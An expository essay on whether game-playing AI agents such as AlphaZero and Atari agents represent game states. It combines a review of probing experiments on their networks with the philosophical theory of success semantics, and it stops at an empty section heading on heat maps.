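# Do game-playing AI agents represent the states of their games? Probing evidence and success semantics

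## What is a game-playing agent, and how is one probed?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses actions in a game and learns from reward, such as points or a win. Such agents play Atari video games, chess, Go, Hex and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, some of them better than any human. The best known, AlphaGo, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, when experts still thought play at that level was at least ten years away, as Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2026).

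Such an agent learns its strategy through training, which stores it as numbers in a neural network that nobody can read like a rulebook. Researchers therefore examine the network's internal activity during play to find out what it has learned about the game. They have recovered the positions of objects on an Atari screen, threats on a chessboard, and even moves that lie some way ahead. For the agent to represent these things, in the sense of having something like a belief about where the ball is, it would need internal states that can be false, not just activity that varies with the game. Whether it has such states depends partly on the experiments and partly on what it takes for a state to mean anything.

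### Learning from reward

These agents learn by reinforcement learning. In a simple example, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For the learning player, the *state* is the number of counters left at its turn, the *actions* are taking one and taking two, and the *reward* is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards under its policy, which in this game is its chance of winning.

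Suppose the agent begins with a value of 0.5 for every pile. It faces four counters and takes one, the opponent takes one, and the agent takes the last two and wins. The learning rule moves the value of each state the agent faced a tenth of the way towards what came next. Working back from the end, the value of two counters rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, and the value of four counters to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.505. One game changes the values very little, but over thousands of games against a competent opponent, the value of three counters falls towards 0, because whichever number the agent takes, the opponent can take the rest. The values of four and five rise towards 1, since from either the agent can leave three. The pattern continues for larger piles, with every multiple of three lost for the player who must move.

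Nobody told the agent about multiples of three. If it stores its values in a table with one entry per pile size, the rule appears in the program only as a pattern in the entries. Chess has far too many positions for a table, so a chess agent uses a neural network instead, which takes the state as input and outputs a policy, a value or both. A network that had to handle piles of any size might learn to compute internally whether the pile size is a multiple of three, or it might rely on something cruder.

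### Pixels and boards

What a network has to work out for itself depends on what it receives. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave theirs nothing but the screen. They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed in the last four frames together, since a single frame leaves out such things as which way the ball is moving. The reward was the change in the score. The network had one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game, and each output estimated the future score that would follow from that action. Training moved the estimate Q(s, a), for action a in state s, towards

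r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

that is, the points just earned plus the estimate for the best action a′ in the next state s′. The factor γ makes later points count for less. This is the backing-up of values from the counter game again, with a network in place of the table. The agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

This input contains no number for the position of the ball, but the console's memory does. An Atari 2600 game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory, which the agent of Mnih and colleagues never received. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented source code to find out which bytes store what in 22 games, so researchers can look up the correct values for every frame.

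Agents for board games usually receive the state of the board directly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which receives a chess position as a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. One grid has a 1 wherever the player has a pawn and a 0 elsewhere, another does the same for knights, and so on for both sides and for the last eight positions, with a few extra grids for castling rights and move counts. Recovering a knight's location from such a network would not be a discovery, because the input already contains it. The interesting features are those the network has to compute, such as whether a piece is pinned or which king is safer. The same is true of Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to join two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain.

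### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

Chess programs have combined two parts since a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, according to Plaat: a search through possible continuations, and an evaluation that gives each position a score. In AlphaZero the evaluation is a neural network. It has a shared body and two output branches, or heads. For a position s it computes

(p, v) = f(s),

where the policy head gives p, a probability for each move, and the value head gives v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

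Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. In training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high probability, good values so far and few visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result counts towards the average value of the moves that led there. A capture that looks good but loses the queen two moves later will get many visits at first, then fewer as simulations reach the loss and lower the capture's average value.

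Say the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after 800 simulations they have 200, 560 and 40 visits. The search probabilities π are then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the second move has overtaken the first. AlphaZero chooses its move from π, and it also keeps π as a lesson. It plays both sides of each game (self-play), starting from a network with random weights, and when the game ends with result r, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

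(r − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. In the example it is about 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The improved network then guides the next searches, which supply better targets. After 44 million such games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion program, and lost none.

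So the network learns to give immediately an answer that previously took 800 simulations to find. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) reports this order in an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. Early in training, the agent's search overrode the network's choices, and the full agent learned to use standard connecting patterns before the network could do so alone. Because the network learns what search finds, it is the natural place to look for what the agent represents. The search tree is an explicit list of moves and numbers that can be read directly.

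### Fitting a probe

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights that stay fixed after training. The results are the layer's *activations*, which change with every position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) examines a chess network with twenty layers before its two heads. Each of these layers produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations.

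No one can look at 16,384 numbers and see a pinned knight. A *probe* is a small model that predicts a feature of the game from the activations. To make one, a researcher collects many positions, labels each for the feature, runs them through the network and records the activations z at one layer. The network itself stays frozen. A linear probe then computes

g(z) = w · z + b,

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Fitting consists in finding the weights w and the bias b that bring g(z) closest to the labels. For a yes-or-no feature, a score above zero can count as yes. What matters is the probe's accuracy on held-out positions, which played no part in the fitting.

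Suppose a probe uses just two activations from a network for the counter game to predict whether the pile is a multiple of three. Fitting the probe on piles of three to six gives weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5.

| Counters | z₁ | z₂ | 2z₁ − z₂ − 0.5 | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (fitting) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | yes | yes |
| 4 (fitting) | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.6 | no | yes |
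| 5 (fitting) | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | no | yes |
| 6 (fitting) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 7 (held out) | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.8 | no | yes |
| 8 (held out) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | no | yes |
| 9 (held out) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 10 (held out) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes | no |

The probe gets three of the four held-out piles right, but so would a baseline that ignored the activations and always answered no. An accuracy means little without such a comparison. For yes-or-no features, McGrath and colleagues balanced their data so that half the positions had the feature and a constant answer could score only 50%. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and penalised large weights to keep its 16,384 weights from fitting chance patterns in the data.

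A chess position already determines all of its features, so a network's computation can't add information about them. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains exactly as much information as the original but is far harder to use. A network can, however, put a feature into a form that a simple probe can read. To test for this, they also fitted probes to the raw input. If pins are much easier to read from layer ten than from the board, the layers in between have made them more accessible. This is also a reason to keep probes linear, because a powerful enough probe could compute the features itself.

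### Why a probe needs a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how large this last problem can be. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language network's activations. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict it. Because the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A larger probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*: 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe did 0.1 points better on the real task, but its score is poor evidence about the network because the probe can learn almost anything.

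For Hex, Lovering and colleagues scrambled the boards instead of the labels. They applied the same random rearrangement of cells to every board, ran the scrambled boards through the network and trained new probes to predict the original labels. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no longer make sense as Hex, so any accuracy the new probes reach is weak evidence that the network knows the game.

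The gap can be very wide. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tests networks on artificial sequence tasks, probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) scored at least 0.9997, while control probes trained on shuffled labels averaged within 0.002 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. But control scores are an imperfect measure of a probe's capacity to memorise, because they also depend on the network. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced its language network with one that had random weights, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe shows only that the feature is not linearly decodable at the chosen place, and that the feature may be there in another form.

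Even a selective probe shows only that activations correlate with a feature, and the agent may not use the information the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers can perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected if the activations represent the feature.

### From correlation to truth

Correlation alone is easy to find. The number of rings in a stump correlates with the age of the tree, and in one sense represents it. Philosophers call this *natural meaning*, and they say smoke means fire in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, natural meaning "does not generate falsity", so if smoke naturally means fire, there must be a fire.

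Tree rings are an imperfect guide to a tree's age. The Laboratory of Tree-Ring Research's *Ring-Growth Anomalies* describes years in which part of a trunk grows no ring, and others in which a tree grows more than one. A forester might therefore count eleven rings in a twelve-year-old tree and get its age wrong, but the mistake would be the forester's, not the tree's.

*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled sheet of paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. This person's state has a *content*, a way it represents the world as being, which is that there is a cat over there. The content gives the state a *truth condition*, which is how the world must be for the state to be true. In this case, there must be a cat over there. Because there is only paper, the content is false, and the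 state is a *misrepresentation*. Many philosophers regard the capacity for this kind of error as essential to representation.

It is hard to explain why this counts as an error. Both cats and blowing paper set off the state, so one could say that its content was "cat or blowing paper" all along, in which case the person made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A more exact record of what sets off the state does not solve it, because the record would list the paper along with the cats.

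The counter game raises the same difficulty. The probe's prediction was false at ten counters, but it does not follow that anything in the network was false. The network may have wrongly classed ten as a multiple of three, or its activations may have stood for some looser property that ten really has, or, like the rings, for nothing that could be right or wrong. The table of activations is the same in each case. Success semantics ties a belief's truth condition to the success of the actions it causes, so applying it would mean examining what the agent does when faced with ten counters. What, beyond a reliable correlation with the game, would make a state of the agent true or false?

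## What does success semantics say makes a belief true?

Success semantics defines the truth of a belief in terms of action. A belief leads its owner to act in certain ways, and those actions succeed only if the world is a certain way. The belief is true if and only if the world is that way. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930.

### The chicken and the caterpillars

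In *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey imagines a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because it has had unpleasant experiences with them. He suggests that we can say the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them for this reason.

Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if they are poisonous. If they aren't, the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey proposes that any actions that are useful if and only if p might be called a belief that p, and that such a belief is true if p. On this proposal, the chicken believes that the caterpillars are *poisonous*, rather than *striped* or *like the one that made me ill*, because avoiding them is useful only if they are poisonous.

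Suppose a harmless species with the same markings moves into the yard, and the chicken avoids it too. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the content of the chicken's belief might have been "poisonous or harmless with the same markings" all along. But avoidance is useful only with the poisonous species, so on Ramsey's proposal the chicken is mistaken about the harmless one.

Ramsey offered the proposal cautiously ("it might well be held") and only for beliefs of this simple kind, before turning to beliefs that people express in words. But he kept the practical view of belief. He called a belief a "map by which we steer" in a 1929 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019).

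### Whyte's formula

In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's remark into a theory of all beliefs. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes his formula, which one can put like this:

In success semantics, a condition is the truth condition of a belief if it guarantees that any action the belief and a desire would together cause will fulfil that desire.

For Ramsey's chicken, the actions themselves were the belief, but here the belief is an inner state that causes actions only in combination with desires. Suppose someone believes that there is water in a flask. If they are thirsty, the belief makes them drink from it. If they want to save a plant, they empty the flask into the pot, and if they want to put out a small fire, they empty it onto the flames. The results have little in common, but all three actions succeed only if there is water in the flask. Dokic and Engel (2004),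 in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that the truth condition is this constant requirement and not the results, which change with the desire. The formula includes "any desire" to pick out the requirement that stays constant.

The words "would cause" matter too, because they cover actions that the person never performs. A false belief can be useful on a particular day. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) describes someone who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. The same belief would lead them to fail in many other situations, for instance if they went by the station clock.

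A truth condition must do more than guarantee success. If water in the flask guarantees success, so does water in the flask on a Tuesday, but the day is irrelevant to whether the belief is true. Ramsey's "if and only if" excludes the day, since the actions also succeed on other days. The lucky traveller shows that an individual action can succeed even when the belief behind it is false, but Whyte, like Dokic and Engel, holds that all the actions a belief could lead to will succeed only if the belief is true.

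The formula also applies only to full beliefs. Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not and cancels a picnic to avoid getting wet. As Dokic and Engel point out, nobody would say that staying at home succeeds on condition that it either rains or doesn't. In their view, the theory first defines a belief in rain by what a person fully convinced of rain would do, and only then can one ask how strongly somebody holds it. This restriction will matter for any system that outputs probabilities.

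### Why the desire comes first

We have to know an agent's goal before we can say when its actions succeed. The chicken's avoidance of the caterpillars counts as a belief about poison only because the chicken is better off without poison. If it were looking for poison, avoiding the caterpillars would serve its purpose only when they were harmless, so the same behaviour would be a belief that they were harmless.

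Success semantics can't define a desire for chocolate as a state that causes actions which lead to chocolate if the agent's beliefs are true. That definition would be circular, because it relies on the truth of beliefs, which success semantics is meant to explain.

Whyte's way out was to look for some desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out the method in three steps:

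1. Some desires, the *basic* ones, get their content from what satisfies them in a way that reinforces behaviour. Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some. The chocolate ends the desire and also makes a trip to the fridge more likely the next time the desire comes up. Both effects are necessary. A glass of sour milk can put an end to a desire for food, but it doesn't encourage anyone to repeat the experience.
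2. With the contents of these desires in hand, Whyte's formula gives the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with them.
3. The remaining desires are for whatever their actions would bring about if those beliefs were true. This step has to cover such things as a desire to be cremated, which nobody is around to have reinforced.

Whyte saw that reinforcement can mislead. Someone who wants real cherries may buy convincing imitations, enjoy them and go back to the same stall. He therefore counted only what would still satisfy the desire in this way however much the person's perception improved, since someone with sharper senses would notice the fakes. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't tell which changes in perception are improvements without assuming what the person wants, which makes the account circular again.

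Chandler's simpler objection is that the formula covers *any* desire, so step 2 requires the contents of every desire a belief could combine with, including desires whose contents are only worked out in step 3. Perhaps one could treat the results of step 2 as provisional and correct them as more desires come in, but that would mean working out beliefs and desires together instead of following the three steps in order. The objection matters least for a creature whose desires are few and all basic, so the theory looks more promising for chickens, and possibly for game-playing agents, than for people.

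### How other beliefs enter

According to Rumfitt's *Tempered Pragmatism* (2016), Ramsey's unfinished book *On Truth* traced a person's actions to desires and "the whole system of his beliefs". A true belief can therefore lead to a failed action if another belief is false. Nanay gives the example of someone who wants cookies, thinks there are some in the cupboard, and goes to the kitchen because they think the cupboard is there. If the cupboard is in the hall, the trip fails even though the belief about the cookies is true. Simon Blackburn writes that there may be an "indefinite amount of rubbish" in a person's head that could make an action fail.

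The usual reply is to compare actions. The belief about the cookies also leads its owner to leave cookies off the shopping list, which works out well whichever room the cupboard is in. The belief about the cupboard leads the same person to go to the kitchen for other things kept in the cupboard. From any one action we can work out only what several beliefs jointly require, but the cookie belief must contribute the same thing every time. Nanay likens this to solving simultaneous equations, where one equation with three unknowns settles very little but several that share an unknown may settle it.

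### Obstacles nobody thought of

Suppose, though, that all of the person's beliefs are true, but the cupboard is locked and they never thought about a lock. They get no cookies, and no false belief seems to be to blame. Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that ignorance threatens success as much as error does, so truth can't guarantee success. John Perry had made a similar point about gravity, which Dokic and Engel quote. On the Moon, the movement we normally use to take a drink would throw the water in our faces. If every failure requires a false belief, then everyone who picks up a glass on Earth must have a belief about the strength of gravity.

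Whyte defended success semantics by arguing that agents also believe nothing stands in their way. Nobody sets off for a cupboard they think they can't open. If the cupboard is locked, this *no-impediments* belief is false, so a false belief does explain the failure.

Nanay argues that the defence fails on either of two readings of the extra belief. On the first, it is a belief that people need in order to be motivated to act. But people can be motivated without believing that there is no obstacle, as long as they don't believe that there is one. They also try things that they think have only a fair chance of working, and the truth of that belief doesn't guarantee success. On the second reading, the extra belief is defined as whatever must be true, in addition to the other beliefs, for the action to succeed. True beliefs then guarantee success only by definition.

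González de Prado Salas thinks this charge of emptiness goes too far, because we can still learn something by comparing the actions a belief leads to. For example, the belief that the water in a pot is boiling might lead a cook to put pasta in the pot, or to use the water to mark 100°C on a thermometer. Rotten pasta would ruin only the dinner, and a lot of salt in the water would ruin only the thermometer, because salt raises the boiling point. So the truth condition doesn't require the pasta to be fresh or the water to be unsalted. But very low air pressure would ruin both, and so would someone knocking the pot over a second later. Considering more actions would remove some of these shared obstacles, but there may always be others, and any real agent is disposed to do only a limited number of things with a belief. The truth condition may therefore come out as "the water is boiling and nobody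 is about to knock over the pot".

This objection seems to me more serious than the charge of emptiness, and it applies most strongly to simple agents. Success is easier to define for a creature with few desires, but such a creature also performs fewer kinds of action, so there is less to compare.

Dokic and Engel try to keep the guarantee without saying that people have many explicit beliefs about things like glue and gravity. They argue that most of the beliefs an action needs are *implicit*, meaning that the experience of acting would justify them if the agent formed them. Someone who has just lifted a glass and drunk from it is in a position to know that nobody had glued it to the table, even if the question never came up. González de Prado Salas replies that this works only when the action succeeds. A person tugging at a glass that won't move has no experience that would justify the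 belief that it is loose, but the theory needs them to have that false belief to explain why they fail.

### Two ways to loosen the tie

D. H. Mellor kept the link between truth and success but tied it to circumstances. In his example, someone who wants a cider believes that a pub is open and walks there. Mellor claims that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for getting a cider *in its circumstances*, meaning given all the other conditions, known or unknown, on which the outcome depends. Without that qualification it would be neither, because the pub may have run out and there are other ways to get a cider. An unlocked cupboard door would be one of these circumstances, so nobody needs a belief about it. The belief that the pub has cider would pass the same test for this walk, but other desires distinguish the two beliefs. Someone who wants a beer will go to the pub because they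 believe it is open, not because they believe it has cider.

The claim then depends on which circumstances Mellor means. Rumfitt objects that it is trivial if they are the circumstances in which the person gets a cider exactly when the pub is open. He finds a better answer implicit in Mellor's text, that the circumstances are those in which this belief and this desire are each necessary, and together sufficient, for the walk. Someone in those circumstances craves cider, would not go out for anything else, and also believes that they have money, that the pub has cider and so on. This makes the claim substantive but false. Such a person may be wrong about the money and come home from an open pub without a cider, or the pub may be closed and a friend in the car park may hand them a bottle. Because this answer is Rumfitt's reconstruction, a different description of the circumstances might escape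 the objection. One candidate is the conditions under which a kind of creature evolved, which would make the theory a version of teleosemantics.

Rumfitt also objects that Mellor considers only what a belief leads to and neglects what it is based on. Someone pretending that it is raining may do everything a believer would, but pretence, unlike belief, doesn't have to respond to evidence. No change to the success condition will fix this, because the pretender's actions succeed or fail under the same conditions as the believer's.

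Blackburn gave up the guarantee altogether, allowing that true beliefs may lead to failure. He claims that when an action succeeds, and not by luck, the thing represented helps to explain the success. On his account, part of a representation refers to a thing if actions based on representations containing that part typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. A bird's representation of a fly refers to the fly because facts about the fly help to explain the bird's catches. A gust that spoils a catch is not a counterexample, because the condition applies only to successful actions.

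Air and gravity also help to explain the bird's catches. Blackburn suggests comparing successes with failures and excluding whatever is present in both. González de Prado Salas doubts that this gives a definite answer, because what belongs in an explanation depends on who is asking. Someone studying bird flight, for example, will mention the air and may leave out the fly's path. The word "typically" also requires Blackburn to separate normal successes from lucky ones without assuming what the bird represents, and counting how often each occurs won't separate them.

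*Representational Content and the Keys to Success* discusses a worry from Peter Godfrey-Smith that applies to all of these theories. We often explain a success by saying that the agent had a true belief, but if truth is defined through success, this seems to explain nothing. The paper defends the theories by explaining how ascribing content can still make good explanations available. The worry looks manageable in the chicken's case, at least, because the poison in the caterpillars explains why avoiding them was beneficial, and one can test for poison without knowing anything about the chicken.

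### Nanay's narrower version

Nanay returns to Ramsey's restriction and applies the theory only to the states that immediately guide an action, which he calls *pragmatic representations*. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly what it weighs, or their hand will go to the wrong place, open too little or lift too hard.

He argues that these states are not beliefs, citing a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss at first and then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they have practised some more. They see the basket in front of them throughout this last stage, and their beliefs about where it is don't change. Something that guides their throws does change, so it can't be one of those beliefs.

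For such a state R, Nanay replaces the guarantee with a probability. C is the correctness condition of R if C makes the action that R guides more likely to succeed:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C).

This has to hold whatever else is in the agent's mind. The belief about the cookies fails this test, because whether its truth helps depends on the person's other beliefs. A correct representation of the apple's position helps the hand reach it whatever else the person has got wrong. Nanay also excludes any action that is part of a larger one whose chances of success the state also improves. Reaching for an apple, for example, is part of grasping it, and a state that guides the grasp improves the chances of both, so the reach doesn't count.

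In exchange, Nanay gives up the guarantee that acting on a correct state will succeed. The apple might explode at a touch even if the agent represented its location correctly. His theory also no longer covers beliefs, so some other theory has to explain what makes a belief true, such as the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard or that a pub is open. The contents that remain are also rather coarse. Archibald Leach and Cary Grant were the same man, so a person who wants to slap Leach makes the same movement as a person who wants to slap Grant. Nanay accepts that the same state guides the hand in both cases, representing where the face is but not whose it is.

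Even this modest version may not determine a single content. González de Prado Salas considers what it implies for a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. If the frog is in the Northern hemisphere, a catch is more likely if the fly is there too. A catch is also more likely if the fly is slightly to the right of the spot the frog aims at, because the tongue sometimes drifts and a fly that isn't there could be anywhere in the universe.

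The example of the neighbouring spot depends on where flies usually are. Suppose the frog has good eyes, so that the fly is at the spot it aims at 90% of the time, at the neighbouring spot just to the right 5% of the time, and out of reach the other 5%. The frog catches 80% of the flies at the spot it aims at and 10% of those at the neighbouring spot. The chance of a catch is then 0.1 if the fly is at the neighbouring spot and 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.76, if it is not. For this frog, the fly being at the neighbouring spot lowers the probability of a catch, so the formula rightly excludes that spot.

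The hemisphere condition is harder to rule out. One could take the belief's content to be the condition that raises the probability of success most, but as González de Prado Salas observes, "the fly is at that spot and there is no gust of wind" raises it more than "the fly is at that spot". The obstacles that Nanay had removed from the theory would then return as part of the belief's content.

### A checklist for candidate states

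Whyte's theory and its successors differ on beliefs, guarantees and circumstances, but under all of them a state must meet three requirements to have a truth condition.

1. **It causes actions.** If the state were different and everything else stayed the same, the agent would sometimes act differently. Tree rings fail here, however well they match the tree's age, because the tree does nothing on account of them.
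2. **The actions have a goal.** Something has to settle what counts as success, and it can't be the content that one is trying to find. For Whyte this is a basic desire. If nothing does, the chicken's avoidance could as well be a belief that the caterpillars are harmless.
3. **Their success depends on a condition in the world.** The actions should tend to succeed when the condition holds and to fail when it doesn't. One should also be able to tell it apart from other conditions that happen to go along with it, which is easier if the state guides several kinds of action.

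A state that meets all three requirements can still be false. It is false when it is guiding behavior and the condition doesn't hold, even if the behavior succeeds, as when a traveller whose watch runs fast catches the train.

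## What can be read out of the networks of Atari agents?

Atari games are a demanding test of what an agent represents because the agent has to work out nearly everything from the picture. A full frame has 210 by 160 pixels, and in Pong the ball takes up only a few of them. The input doesn't label those pixels as a ball or identify which paddle is the agent's. Researchers can check a probe by comparing its predictions with the values in the console's memory.

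### The first probes of trained agents

Anand and colleagues took labels for 308 variables from this memory. Pong has six: the vertical position of each paddle, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, has 35, most of which describe the bricks.

A byte can take 256 values, so their linear probe computed 256 scores from a network's activations and chose the value with the highest score. They fitted it on 35,000 frames, tested it on 10,000 others and reported its F1 score, which combines two quantities. Suppose the ball is at height 100 in 30 of the test frames, and the probe answers "100" in 20 frames, 15 of them correctly. Its *precision* is 15/20 = 0.75 and its *recall* is 15/30 = 0.5, so

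F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

Always giving the most common answer earns little on this measure, because it misses every other value.

Most of their experiments compared ways of training a network without reward. In an appendix, they also probed agents that had learned to play over 50 million frames of training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This widely used method adjusts the policy in small steps to favour actions that turned out better than expected. The table gives F1 scores on frames from the agents' own play. ST-DIM, the researchers' own method, trains a network without reward to recognise which frames follow one another.

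| Game | Most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent | ST-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Mean of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

On average, the state of the game was harder to read from the trained agents' networks than from a network with random weights. Poor play doesn't explain this, at least in Pong, where the agent averaged 21 points, the maximum. Tennis was the only game whose state was easier to read from the agent's network than from the random one, and the agent lost at Tennis on average.

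The design of the network may partly explain how an agent can win every point in Pong even though a probe can't recover the ball's position from its activations. The agents computed their actions from the probed activations with a single linear layer. The activations only need to let that layer choose between "move up" and "move down", so they could be the same for many positions of the ball. But the probe has to predict the exact position, and a prediction one pixel off counts as no better than one fifty pixels off.

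The reward matters too, because an agent that never scores gets no signal about which parts of the screen are worth encoding. The agents fell furthest behind the random network in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and their average reward was zero or less in all three.

A random network is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because random weights scramble the picture but keep much of the information in it. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, left the image-processing layers of some Pong agents at their random starting weights and trained only the layers above. Of three agents trained with the same recipe, two reached expert level using 7 and 11 of the 64 neurons in the next layer. The third used 5 and levelled off at 14 points. A good Pong policy can apparently work with very little information, so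 training by reward may not lead an agent to keep a full description of the screen.

Anand and colleagues call their results on trained agents preliminary and ask for a thorough study of other policies and models. They tested one training method with one network design, so it would be rash to conclude that Atari agents in general don't encode the ball.

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody had shown that scores on such probes correlate with success in the game. The contrast between Pong and Tennis supports this objection. Their own probes instead predict whether a reward occurs in the current state and which action an expert would take. Across nine games, networks that did better on the reward probe also led to better play. This result helps in choosing a network but doesn't show what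 the network encodes about the ball.

Two newer studies probed agents trained by reward in other environments. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) looks at an agent that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Probes for whether the cheese was at one particular spot reached F1 scores of about 99% in most of the network. F1 was already 99.88% at the first layer's output, so the later layers preserved this information and did not have to compute it. F1 fell to 81% at the layer that scores the actions.

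*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, for agents that have to keep track of the hidden state of a simple machine. It reports how much of the possible improvement over a constant answer a probe achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. The probe in the counter game, which did no better than a constant "no", has a recovery of 0. The study also tests probes on random play, because a skilled agent may keep the game in so few states that a probe has little to tell apart.

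### Networks that predict the screen

Probes do much better on *world models*, which are networks trained to predict what the screen will show next from the earlier frames and the agent's action. An agent can practise on these predictions instead of in the real game. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates each new frame by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

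Zhang's linear probes estimated each position as a number, and their score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that always predicts the average position has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R². Near misses lower R² only slightly, so these values can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above. The best layer of each model gave the following results for Breakout.

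| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that a linear probe can read the paddle and the score directly from the screen, so the perfect values for them in the other rows are not evidence that the models computed anything. The results for the ball are better evidence, because the probe fails on raw pixels and does fairly well on both models. Even so, the prediction part of IRIS adds little. The step that compresses the frame already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten layers of the transformer raise it only to 0.85. In Pong, which has no bricks, probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND.

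Zhang also intervened on IRIS while it was predicting Breakout. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space along which the probe's estimate of the ball's position increases. Zhang pushed the activations of one layer along this direction by various amounts and measured how much the predicted next symbols changed. The size of the change correlated with the size of the push at 0.97. Pushing along the paddle's direction had about sixteen times as much effect as pushing along the ball's.

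Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the new position. Almost any edit would change the predictions more as it got stronger. *When Does Reward Teach State?* therefore compares each edit with an equally large one in a random direction, and checks whether the agent's action changes to the one the edit should produce.

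Even with better interventions, these results would be about the world model, not the policy. A world model has to encode the ball to predict the next frame correctly, while a policy needs the ball only as far as it helps to earn reward. The two can also differ in quality within one system. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) isolates the world models of five agents that learn partly from predicted experience, and finds a clear gap in quality between the models and the agents that learned from them. It finds similar gaps across a standard set of 26 Atari games.

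### Heat maps and their critics

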